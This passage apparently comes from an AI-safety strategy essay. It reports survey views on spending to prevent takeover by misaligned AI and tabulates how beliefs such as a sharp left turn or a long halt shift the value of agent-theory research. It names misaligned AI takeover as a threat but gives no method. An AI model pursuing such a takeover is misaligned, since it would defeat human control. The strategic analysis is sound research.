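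Respondents who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. One commenter complained that the organizers had mostly invited people with similar views, whose views represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organizer accepted that selection and the suggested reading could have had some effect, but thought the commenter exaggerated the reading's influence.

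Neither the leaders nor the general AI researchers rated agent theory separately. In the surveys that come closest to measuring this, most researchers rate it below experiments, but the results don't show how much of this comes from doubt that a theory is needed and how much from doubt that one can be found or used. A better survey would have each person estimate the probabilities of the three worlds and the gains from each kind of work.

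### How each belief moves the rating

With the gains used here, moving 10 points of probability from world A to world B adds 0.19 to the value of agent theory. Moving 10 points from B to C subtracts 0.2, and moving 10 points from A to C subtracts 0.01, because agent theory adds little in A. A belief that can cause more than one of these shifts has no fixed effect on the value of agent theory.

| Belief | What it changes | Effect on the rating of agent theory |
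|---|---|---|
| Alignment will fail at a sharp left turn | Moves probability from A to B, or to C if the turn comes too soon | Up if theory can arrive in time, otherwise slightly down |
| Progress will be gradual and problems will appear early | Moves probability from B to A | Down |
| Findings about weak systems transfer to strong ones | Moves probability from B to A | Down |
| There is only one critical try | Makes every kind of preparation more valuable | No fixed direction; up if rehearsal teaches little |
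| Alignment is very hard | Moves probability from A to B, then from B to C | No fixed direction; up at first, then down |
| Powerful AI will arrive soon | Leaves less time for others to find the theory, but may move probability from B to C | No fixed direction |
| Catastrophe is likely | Makes A less likely without dividing the rest between B and C | No fixed direction |
| A long halt is likely | Moves probability from C to B | Usually up, most of all for extreme pessimists |
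| Powerful AI will be a neural network much like today's | Lowers the gain from agent theory in B | Down, though theory about neural networks gains |
| Developers would use a theory if they had one | Raises the gain from agent theory in A and B | Up |
| AI will soon do good theoretical research | May move probability from C to B, but lowers what a human theorist adds | No fixed direction |
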